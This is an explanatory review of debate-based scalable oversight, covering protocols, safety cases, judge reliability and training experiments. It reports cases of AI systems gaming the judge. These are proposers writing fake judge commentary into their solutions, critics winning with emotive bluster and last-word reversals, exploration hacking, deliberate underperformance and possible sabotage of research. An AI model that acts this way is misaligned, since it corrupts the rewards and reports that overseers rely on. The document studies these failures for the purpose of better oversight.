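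The time human judging takes also depends on how much a person must understand before each judgement. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory this can be enough, just as a beginner can check that each move in a game of Go is legal and then count the score. But they expect people to make more mistakes this way. To save human time, they suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates.

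### Probabilities in place of a search for the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to address obfuscated arguments. The proposer (the prover) still breaks its claim into subclaims. The critic (the estimator) gives each subclaim a probability of being true, instead of having to name a false one.

In the example with ten ranges, the critic knows that one subclaim is false but not which, so it can give each a probability of 0.9. A proposer who doesn't know where the flaw is can't show that any particular 0.9 is wrong. Formally, the critic's estimates are computationally indistinguishable from the truth, meaning that no feasible computation can tell them apart. The proposer should then no longer be able to win by hiding a flaw from everyone, including itself. If the proposer obfuscates again in the next round, the analysis limits the resulting error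 in the critic's probability to 1/q² for q subclaims, or 0.01 for ten.

Small errors like these are harmless only if they don't change the conclusion, a condition called stability. Suppose a conclusion needs all of 100 independent subclaims to be true, and all of them are. If the critic gives each a probability of 0.99 instead of 1, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 0.37. A conclusion that needed only 60 of the 100 would hardly be affected. Debate is therefore poorly suited to long chains of deduction. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that the protocol gives no answer when stability fails, so the failure makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it give false answers. That is reassuring only if most of the questions developers care about are stable, which nobody has shown.

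According to Irving, the proposer must also know how to answer its own subclaims correctly. Buhl and colleagues add that it is unclear whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct the two players. They also note that a proposer could use a term in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim looks true but the overall claim doesn't follow from them. Cross-examination can catch this but prover-estimator debate can't, and Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol will combine the two.

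### A judge who is consistently wrong

All these protocols take the judge's final decisions as given. Suppose that the judge of the prime-counting debate thinks every odd number is prime and no even number is. A proposer that correctly says there are six primes below 16 will lose, because the critic can lead the debate to 9 or 15, and the judge will rule that the proposer has missed a prime. The winning answer is eight, the number of odd numbers below 16. The debate has worked perfectly, but it has counted the numbers this judge would call prime instead of the actual primes.

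Buhl and colleagues therefore separate two claims. They imagine an exhaustive process, M, that works through every argument and counterargument, with the judge ruling at the end of every branch. M would have far too many branches to run in practice. The first claim is that debate reaches the same result as M by following a single branch. The second is that M's results are true, which depends on the judge.

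Random mistakes are expected to cancel out over training, so the main concern is systematic error. Adding judges reduces random error but can make systematic error worse. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each of them right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, the majority is right only about 35% of the time.

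The bias Irving and colleagues had in mind is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe. Because a debate follows only one line of argument, it may rest on premises that both AI systems accept and the human does not. Irving and colleagues suggest using majority votes, training judges, giving better judges more weight, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. Buhl and colleagues would also let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. They think that good human input will be among the hardest parts of the scheme to secure. Developers can measure judges' errors in mathematics, where they know the answers, but the same judges may make other errors elsewhere. AI judges make errors of their own, and Carro and colleagues found that weaker AI models, unlike people, did not correct their judgements through debate.

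### What a safety case would need

Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case to find out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate training. In a safety case, a developer lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will not cause serious harm where it is used. Their hypothetical system is an AI agent, slightly more capable than people, that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent works for perhaps twelve hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, does one to two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

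The argument requires the reward to favour correct answers. Specifically, when both players play about as well as possible, the agent should be wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′. To meet this requirement, the protocol has to deal with obfuscated arguments and the judges have to be free of serious systematic error. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so their argument doesn't depend on what the model believes.

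Training also has to reach that level of play. Developers can see when further training stops improving the scores, but the players could then be stuck at a point where neither can improve by small changes, even though much better strategies exist. As evidence that training can find the best strategies, Buhl and colleagues cite a result about simpler games, small enough to write out in full as a table, but they call this evidence weak.

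A model might also deliberately avoid the best strategies, which researchers call exploration hacking. If it never tries certain winning moves, such as a counterargument it is hiding from people, training can't reinforce them. The safety case needs evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards in this way. Developers could sample many outputs from a model they trust and keep the best, since the trained model should have found strategies at least that good. They could also freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it was not avoiding better strategies. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee. In 2026 Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training removed deliberate underperformance more slowly under weak judges and in longer debates.

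The agent must then stay accurate in deployment, where its tasks will differ from those in training. Buhl and colleagues would continue debate training throughout deployment so that the error rate never exceeds a somewhat higher limit, ε. The possible loss between updates is about ρ × k, where ρ is the most that a single decision can cost and k is the number of decisions between updates. If each decision could cost £1,000 and the agent is updated after every 50, the possible loss is £50,000. The method suits only settings where this loss is small compared with what is at stake.

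Finally, the remaining errors must be too few to cause a disaster. The sketch assumes that every error is as harmful as possible, so whether there are few enough depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage would take. If a run involves 2,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%, the expected number of bad actions is two. If sabotage takes twenty, it will probably fail. But the same average error rate could also come from many faultless runs and one run full of errors, so the developer would need evidence that errors do not cluster. Buhl and colleagues raise a similar worry about copies of the agent that coordinate across runs.

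They do not think anyone can make a strong version of this argument with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for tending to justify a system after its development, whereas safety engineers in other industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because the sketch sets conditions on training and continues into deployment.

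### Irving and Yudkowsky

Irving, by then chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about superhuman AI, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that Yudkowsky began by saying he expected superalignment (aligning AI systems much more capable than people) to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

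Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a better protocol would not be enough to refute it. The gaps in the safety case support his claim. A developer would have to get the judging, the exploration and the deployment right together, and a failure in judging or exploration might not show up in the scores. According to Elasky and colleagues, 2025 research on four oversight games found that debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and overseen, but that every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. A capable system might also manipulate the judge. Irving and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's 2002 warning that a sufficiently capable AI might talk a person into something dangerous through text alone.

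They replied to that warning that one short sentence is unlikely to be enough, and that in a debate made of short statements the other player can win by exposing the attempt. The stronger case for Irving's optimism comes from the safety case, which he co-wrote. It only requires people to show that a model is not giving up substantial reward, which is a much better-defined problem than saying what scheming is or detecting it. It also doesn't try to cover extremely superhuman systems. If a slightly superhuman system could do trustworthy alignment research under tight restrictions, people would not have to solve the hardest version of the alignment problem unaided.

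This narrows the problem, but it depends heavily on the reward, because a model that explores thoroughly under a bad reward will only become better at exploiting it. The gaps that Buhl and colleagues list show that nobody can yet make the full argument. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that today's institutions will not be able to make it, and a list of unsolved problems can't establish that.

### Better rewards without a guarantee

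Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind justify debate without relying on these theorems. They suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. In their runs without a critic, the proposer always learned to hack the judge. They add the critic to prevent this, so that training reinforces fewer bad habits that could generalize.

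For this purpose, the critic can argue one-sidedly, as long as the judge ranks the proposer's attempts more accurately with the critic than without it. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the design, but they would not judge individual outputs.

The hoped-for benefit of debate training comes mainly from making rewards more accurate across ordinary tasks, and less from special training sets about honesty or scheming. This is a weaker claim than the safety case, because it sets no limit on the remaining errors, and a rare but serious one could survive. The benefit also depends on starting early, before the models collude, so that competition for reward can keep them from learning to.

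## When does a critic help a weaker judge reach the right verdict?

Researchers can test whether a critic helps a judge by using existing models, with no further training. They show the judge a set of solutions with and without critiques and compare its verdicts with the known answers. These tests show whether the judge can benefit from a critique, but not what the players would do once they began learning from the verdicts. So far, whether critiques help has depended heavily on who the judge is and what it can see.

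### Hidden evidence and visible evidence

In early experiments, the judge could not read the text under debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a long text, and judges did better after these debates than after consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also found gains with language models as the debaters. A debater can help such a judge simply by quoting the decisive sentence. According to Elasky and colleagues, the advantage weakens when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence and not from checking it better.

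In debate training, the judge usually sees the whole solution but has difficulty noticing what is wrong with it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested such tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate did little better than having the judge answer alone. Carro and colleagues interpret those results as showing that debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model, so debate may work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters.

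### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out the rule that transforms example grids and applies it to a new one. In each of five model pairs, the stronger model played both proposer and critic, and the weaker model judged. The gap in ability between the two models varied widely across pairs. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On the programming problems, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7% and its judge, gpt-oss-20B, solved 59.0%.

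The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge that approves nearly everything. The calculation treats correct and incorrect solutions as two classes. For each class:

precision = share of the solutions the judge put in the class that belong there

recall = share of the solutions belonging in the class that the judge put there

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

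Macro-F1 is the mean of two F1 scores, one for the correct solutions and one for the incorrect ones. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 60%. Its F1 is 0.75 for the correct solutions but zero for the incorrect ones, because it rejects none of them, so its macro-F1 is about 0.38. A judge that approves 48 of the 60 correct solutions and rejects 28 of the 40 incorrect ones has F1 scores of 0.8 and 0.7, for a macro-F1 of 0.75.

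The table shows how many points of macro-F1 (on a 0–100 scale) debate added over consultancy. The last two columns cover a reviewed set of correct verdicts and show how often the judge added its own reasoning instead of only summarizing what the speakers had written.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked (consultancy) | Judge checked (debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
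| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped three pairs, and the changes in the other two are within noise. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends partly on the prompt. Simpler instructions improved the judge's results after consultancy, and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat this as the safer estimate.

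Most of the benefit came from catching wrong solutions. In the three pairs that improved, judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues consider false approvals more harmful in training because they reward the proposer for flawed work, while false rejections only withhold a reward. This understates the harm of false rejections, since training makes a correct attempt less likely if its score is below average.

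The extra computation does not seem to explain the gains, at least on code, because giving the judge a second independent consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap.

### Could the metric have produced the gain?

In an online discussion of the results, a commenter objected that macro-F1 rewards balanced guessing. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves 50% of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that approves 90% at random scores about 0.40, even though both are right half the time. A consultant argues unopposed and makes the judge more likely to approve, so debate could look better merely because it lowers the approval rate.

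The researchers' reply on this point is convincing. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge approved 79% of solutions after debate and 86% after consultancy. They calculated that guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, but the measured difference was 14 points. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of correct solutions the judge approves minus the share of incorrect ones it approves. This is zero for any judge that guesses, however often it approves, and debate still did better on all three pairs. Plain accuracy rose too, by about 11 points for each of the puzzle pairs and 8 for the Qwen pair.

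The choice of baseline also matters. The researchers later added mathematics problems, where debate beat consultancy for the gpt-oss pair, with a macro-F1 of 0.746 against 0.682. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it read the solution without further argument, so on those problems the critic only offset the harm from the proposer's advocacy. For the three pairs in the table that gained, debate also beat the judge reading the solution alone, by 15 to 19 points. Proposer-only training is closer to the judge reading the solution alone than to consultancy, so that is the relevant baseline for deciding whether to add a critic.

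### Checking a critique or trusting it

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treats the critique as a claim to check.

In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judge could already classify solutions about as well as the critic could. The critic in the smaller Qwen pair was 0.7 points better than its judge, and the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse. It isn't enough that models find checking easier than solving, because that was true of the stronger model in all five pairs. These models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but classified 76% to 91% of solutions correctly.

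Their judges also checked less for themselves when there was a critic. When gpt-oss-20B judged alone or with a consultant, it worked something out for itself in 67% to 82% of the verdicts reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 31%, or in 16% when the critic made only an opening statement. It tended instead to cite the critic's statements as evidence.

These results can't show which condition matters more, because they held together in three pairs and failed together in the other two. The pairs that gained were also the most capable, so general ability might explain both conditions. Elasky and colleagues call their diagnosis a hypothesis. They suggest that developers measure whether the critic classifies more accurately than the judge on their own tasks before relying on debate.

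It is also unclear how much the better judges checked. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own, which could result from careful checking or from copying the critic's verdict. On the programming problems, the researchers later found that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Problems the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which would explain part of the drop. Still, the researchers concluded that the judge was probably accepting the critic's verdict without checking it much of the time, even though they had told it to verify the solution for itself. The checking rates in the table don't rule this out, because they cover only verdicts that turned out to be right.

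This matters for training because the critic in these experiments was free to agree with the proposer. A judge that copied an honest and more capable critic would do well. In most debate training, the critic must always object, and it gets a higher reward when the judge believes a false objection. The commenter who questioned the metric also said that the format looked more like an aid for a grader than an adversarial debate. The gains show that a stronger model can pass useful information to a weaker one, but not that the judge could extract it from a critic that was trying to win.

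Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairs that gained, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. One critique is therefore the more efficient choice for labelling solutions. Rebuttals could still deter critics from inventing flaws during training, but these experiments could not detect that because no critic was learning from its results.

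### Making the judge commit first

A judge can also trust the proposer's solution too readily. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge, with no critic. The test used grade-school mathematics problems and wrong answers from a model that had already learned to win this judge's approval. When the judge just scored the answers, it approved about nine in ten of the wrong ones. When it was told to recompute each answer independently and reject it if uncertain, it still approved 71.9% on a test of 128 questions.

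Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposer's. False approvals fell to 1.2%. The judge could still see the proposer's solution throughout, so only the order of its work had changed. It could already solve the problems, and its own written answers were right 97% of the time. Under the recompute prompt, the proposer's answer had evidently biased the judge's working towards it, an effect known as anchoring.

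There is a simple limit on how often a judge that works this way can be fooled. If it reaches its own answer independently and approves only an exact match, it approves a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself:

false approval rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy on those problems

Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems when it couldn't see the proposer's answer, so the limit is 7%. The 71.9% under the recompute prompt is far above that, which is how Zhou knows the judge wasn't really working independently. The limit holds only if the two models make unrelated mistakes. If the judge and the proposer are copies of one model with the same misconceptions, they may agree on wrong answers more often.

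The guarantee is nearly useless for a judge that can't solve the problem. A judge that is right 10% of the time has a limit of 90%. In Zhou's programming experiments, a small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and a judge picked one it approved of. Zhou measured how far the judge's approval rate for the selected programs exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. Committing first reduced this excess from 38 percentage points to 23 with an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 points to 64 with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

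A judge can also become useless by rejecting correct work it can't reproduce. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. If Flash approved only solutions that matched its own, it could confirm at most about a fifth of Pro's correct ones. But with a critic, Flash reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 on those puzzles. This was possible because a critic can point to a particular inconsistency in a grid, and seeing it is much easier than discovering the puzzle's rule.

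So the two methods suit different problems. When the judge can solve the problem, writing down its own answer takes little compute and works very well, and a critic adds little. Debate has to justify its extra compute on problems the judge can't solve, where the judge has to rely on the critic to some extent. Zhou's method also needs an answer that the judge can match exactly. Zhou suggests that for open-ended work a judge might commit to a grading rubric in advance, but did not test this. It is also unclear how a judge that had committed to a wrong answer would respond to a correct critic, since it might become anchored to its mistake.

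### People and AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges on factual questions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, over three turns of up to 100 words. The debater with the true statement cited Concorde, and its opponent replied that you cannot ban something that "doesn't functionally exist."

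The study analysed 507 people across five experiments. Each judge picked a statement before the debate and again afterwards. The main result comes from the 92 who read one debate and then answered the same question again. Of these, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards.

The debates seem to have moved people towards the truth. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 changed to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began right changed to the wrong one. The group started below the 50% that guessing would give on average, so some of the rise could come from people who guessed twice, but then both groups should have switched at about the same rate. Accuracy after the debates was 57.6%, which is low for verdicts that would serve as rewards.

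Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, who argued for either the true statement or the false one. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change within noise, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68. After debates, more confident verdicts were also somewhat more likely to be right. In a pooled sample that included judges from another experiment, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Developers could use only the confident verdicts as rewards, but in this sample they would have had to discard nearly three-quarters of all verdicts.

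The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Carro and colleagues think these judges had probably seen most of the facts in training and had little to learn from a debate. That fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that the critic needs an advantage over the judge. But a judge with more to learn doesn't necessarily gain more. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what guessing would give.

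In further tests, the researchers instructed half of the AI judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and the other half to hold a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each judge to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to revise it if the reasons were strong enough. A judge that didn't change its answer may simply have been following the first instruction.

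### Adding more judges

One way to compensate for an unreliable judge is to ask several. Carro and colleagues took individual answers from people who had read the same debate, combined them afterwards into groups of three, and used each group's majority verdict. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised the second figure to 65.3%. Voting itself contributed only a little of the improvement, since about 59% of individuals were right after the debate across the experiments that supplied the groups.

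Discussing the debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Discussion could make AI judges perform worse. Scores for panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when the copies had to reach a consensus, because they tended to switch to the majority view. Even without a required consensus, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for a judge in the majority. Minority judges with a true belief gave up the right answer more often (26%) than those with a false belief adopted it (18%). This fits poorly with the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute, although these judges were following instructions about what to believe, not competing to win as debaters would.

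Discussion improved the results of seven-judge panels drawn from several models, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but not those of panels made up of seven copies of one model. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic persona, so the improvement can't be credited to the variety of models alone. Enlarging the panels from three judges to seven brought no significant gain under any voting or discussion rule.

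Combining different judge models also has limits. Zhou required three judges from different model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) to approve an answer unanimously, and they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that had been optimized against the Qwen judge. Each judge scored how plausible an answer looked, and the accepted wrong answers looked plausible to all three. A critic can in principle correct such a shared mistake by giving the judges a reason to check the step they all missed.

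### Judging research proposals

All of these tasks have known answers. There is little evidence on critics for tasks without known answers, though two studies show how well judges do alone.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. Measured against expert judgements, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, approved every sound proposal but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones, for a macro-F1 of 26.6 out of 100. Critics corrected this kind of leniency on code and puzzles, but a more aggressive prompt also corrected much of it on these proposals. The model then caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals and still approved 74.4% of the sound ones, which raised its macro-F1 to 58.7. A test of debate on research proposals would therefore have to show that a critic does better than a more aggressive prompt.

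*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody knows which proposal would have led to better research, so the benchmark uses ten safety researchers' opinions as labels. The researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time.

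The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and nearly all the others scored within the range expected by chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 comparisons, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. Still, none came close to the researchers.

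Some of the errors look correctable. The full paper by Baig and colleagues reports that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. More reasoning helped Fable 5, raising its score from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

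*TASTE* tested single judges rather than debate. One commenter thought the researchers and the model both had too little to work with, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the model used few tokens and could not search the web. Another raised the possibility of letting the models debate, since the researchers had been able to talk. But discussion alone did not make the researchers more consistent. Their agreement with colleagues outside the discussion was 53% before it and 49% after it. For judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident, agreement was 59% before the discussion and 68% after it.

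These scores are discouraging if Elasky and colleagues are right that the critic must classify better than the judge, because a model that can barely tell which proposal researchers prefer would be little help to a judge making the same choice. But a critic might still be able to find a specific fault, such as a missing control group, even if it can't tell which of two proposals is better overall.

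## What happened when models were trained to win debates?

The first training runs, in 2023 and 2024, fixed each debater's side in advance and hid the evidence from the judge. Two projects in 2026 came closer to proper debate training, because the proposer chose its own answer and the judge could read all of it. In both projects, the critic helped the proposer become more accurate but also learned to win with bluster.

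### Fixed sides and hidden stories

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes training runs on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The judge saw a question, two possible answers and an argument for each, but not the passage. One model, a version of Claude 2, wrote each argument without seeing the other. It could quote the passage, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Each argument earned more reward the more strongly the judge preferred the answer it supported.

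Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers. The judge's accuracy on 500 questions held back for testing rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. Yet Arnesen and colleagues later wrote that this work had failed to show significant increases in judge accuracy.

Both descriptions are defensible. The rise compares the judge before and after its own training. A second judge, which trained on the same questions without any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first had evidently become better at weighing arguments. But stronger debaters did not clearly make any given judge more accurate, and that is the effect that training debaters is supposed to have. The rise is also small for a test of this size. With one verdict per question, its standard error would be about 2.7 points, so 4.6 points falls short of the two standard errors that researchers usually ask for. (The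 published figures pool arguments from several debaters on the same questions, so the real uncertainty is hard to work out.)

Arnesen and colleagues kept the hidden passage and the assigned sides but did not update the judge during debate training. Their debater was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the researchers continued the debate from each speech to a verdict. They then trained the model to favour the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had first fine-tuned on human verdicts, because the standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. On 433 test questions, judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debaters than with the same debaters before this training, while training consultants brought no such gain.

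Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training. Trained consultants repeated themselves, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in the first. The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge that neither group had trained against. The correlation between win rates under GPT-4o and under the training judge was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the training judge's quirks.

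Refutation contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was just as accurate after one round of speeches, when neither side could answer the other, as after two. When it read two consultants' separate speeches side by side, it was right 75% of the time, against 77% for debate. So the judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers. The runs did not settle whether debate training can make a model's own answers more accurate, which Michael, a co-author, names as the real goal.

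### A proposer that improves while its judge gets worse

One of the two 2026 projects, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The team compared four runs. One rewarded the proposer for matching the known answers, and another was an open consultancy, in which the judge scored the proposer with no critic involved. The other two were debates, one with a single critique and one with a critique, a rebuttal and a closing statement from the critic.

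Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. Final accuracy in both debate runs fell between that of the consultancy run and the known-answer run, as the team had hoped. When the team repeated the comparison with Qwen3-30B-A3B itself as the judge, the runs were no longer clearly separate. That judge could classify nearly every solution correctly from the start, so a critic had little to add.

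Meanwhile, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after about 50 training steps with the longer debate, mainly because it was rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. Even when it had found no mistake, it called the solution incomplete or below the standard of a proof. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first critique and then declare the solution wrong in its closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics worked on the Qwen judge, but more slowly.

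The proposer's accuracy can still rise as long as the judge scores correct solutions higher on average, but learning becomes harder. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge at first approves 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 84% of the time. After the critic has learned to bluster, the judge approves 20% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones, and is right only 35% of the time. Correct solutions are still approved more often, but the gap has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 15, so random variation in the verdicts obscures more of it. The gap would vanish if the critic could persuade the judge to reject everything, so a longer run might have ended differently.

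The evidence from this project is thin. Each result comes from one random seed, and the team had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. Kenton and colleagues also note that the model had nearly mastered this dataset before training began. They think this is why the team artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement could come from the model learning to solve problems within that limit.

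### A judge that held up

Kenton and colleagues ran a larger experiment at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as the players and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and still left the model being trained room to improve. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that and soon passed it. The researchers did three proposer-only runs, four debate runs with slightly different settings, and one run with known answers.

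They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth using four counts:

TP = correct solutions approved, FN = correct solutions rejected

FP = incorrect solutions approved, TN = incorrect solutions rejected

Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge that guesses scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 65 of those and 10 of the 30 incorrect ones. The correlation between its verdicts and the solutions' correctness is 0.63. If a proposer then learns to fool the judge into approving 69 correct solutions and 27 incorrect ones, the correlation falls to 0.20, although accuracy only drops from 85% to 72%. The correlation also falls if a critic makes the judge too harsh. If the judge approves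 30 of the correct solutions and 2 of the incorrect ones, it scores 0.36. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling correlation as the sign of judge hacking.

In the proposer-only runs, the reward kept rising while the correlation fell steadily, and proposer accuracy peaked early and then declined. In the debate runs, the correlation remained stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training instead of declining.

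At its peak, proposer accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with proposer-only training and 77.3% with known answers. Debate therefore recovered a little under half of what the lack of an answer key had cost:

gap recovered = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less certain than the gain itself because it depends on a ceiling taken from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of the researchers' 95% interval, the same gain would be about 66% of the gap. They also calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is the higher one, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The four debate runs behaved similarly, which is more reassuring.

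The two-point difference probably understates the practical benefit of debate, because the researchers used the answer key to find each peak. A developer without one would tend to train past the peak in a proposer-only run and keep a model well below 72.6%, whereas stopping late in a debate run does little harm.

Kenton and colleagues don't know why debate's peak was higher. They guess that a judge that stays reliable lets the proposer keep learning mathematics for longer before it starts learning mainly to persuade. They also can't explain why accuracy stopped short of the ceiling.

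The win rate alone can't show whether the players are still learning, since it stays flat if both sides improve together, so the researchers matched each player against versions of its opponent from slightly earlier and slightly later in the run. The critic improved over roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer over the first 40%. They saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which the players forget how to expose lies and lying returns. However, comparing versions only 5% of the run apart could miss a slow cycle.

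### How the unopposed proposer fooled the judge

The critic was preventing problems that appeared in the proposer-only runs. In those runs, the proposer learned to write commentary into its solutions in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained this commentary by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

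In one problem, a boss puts nine letters, in order, on top of a pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 is already typed before lunch, and the problem asks in how many orders the secretary might type the remaining letters after lunch. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 possibilities, because letter 9 might already be typed or might take any of k + 1 positions in the order. Adding these up over every possible set of leftover letters gives 704. The proposer's solution always put letter 9 first after lunch, which allowed only one order for each set and gave a total of 2⁷ = 128.

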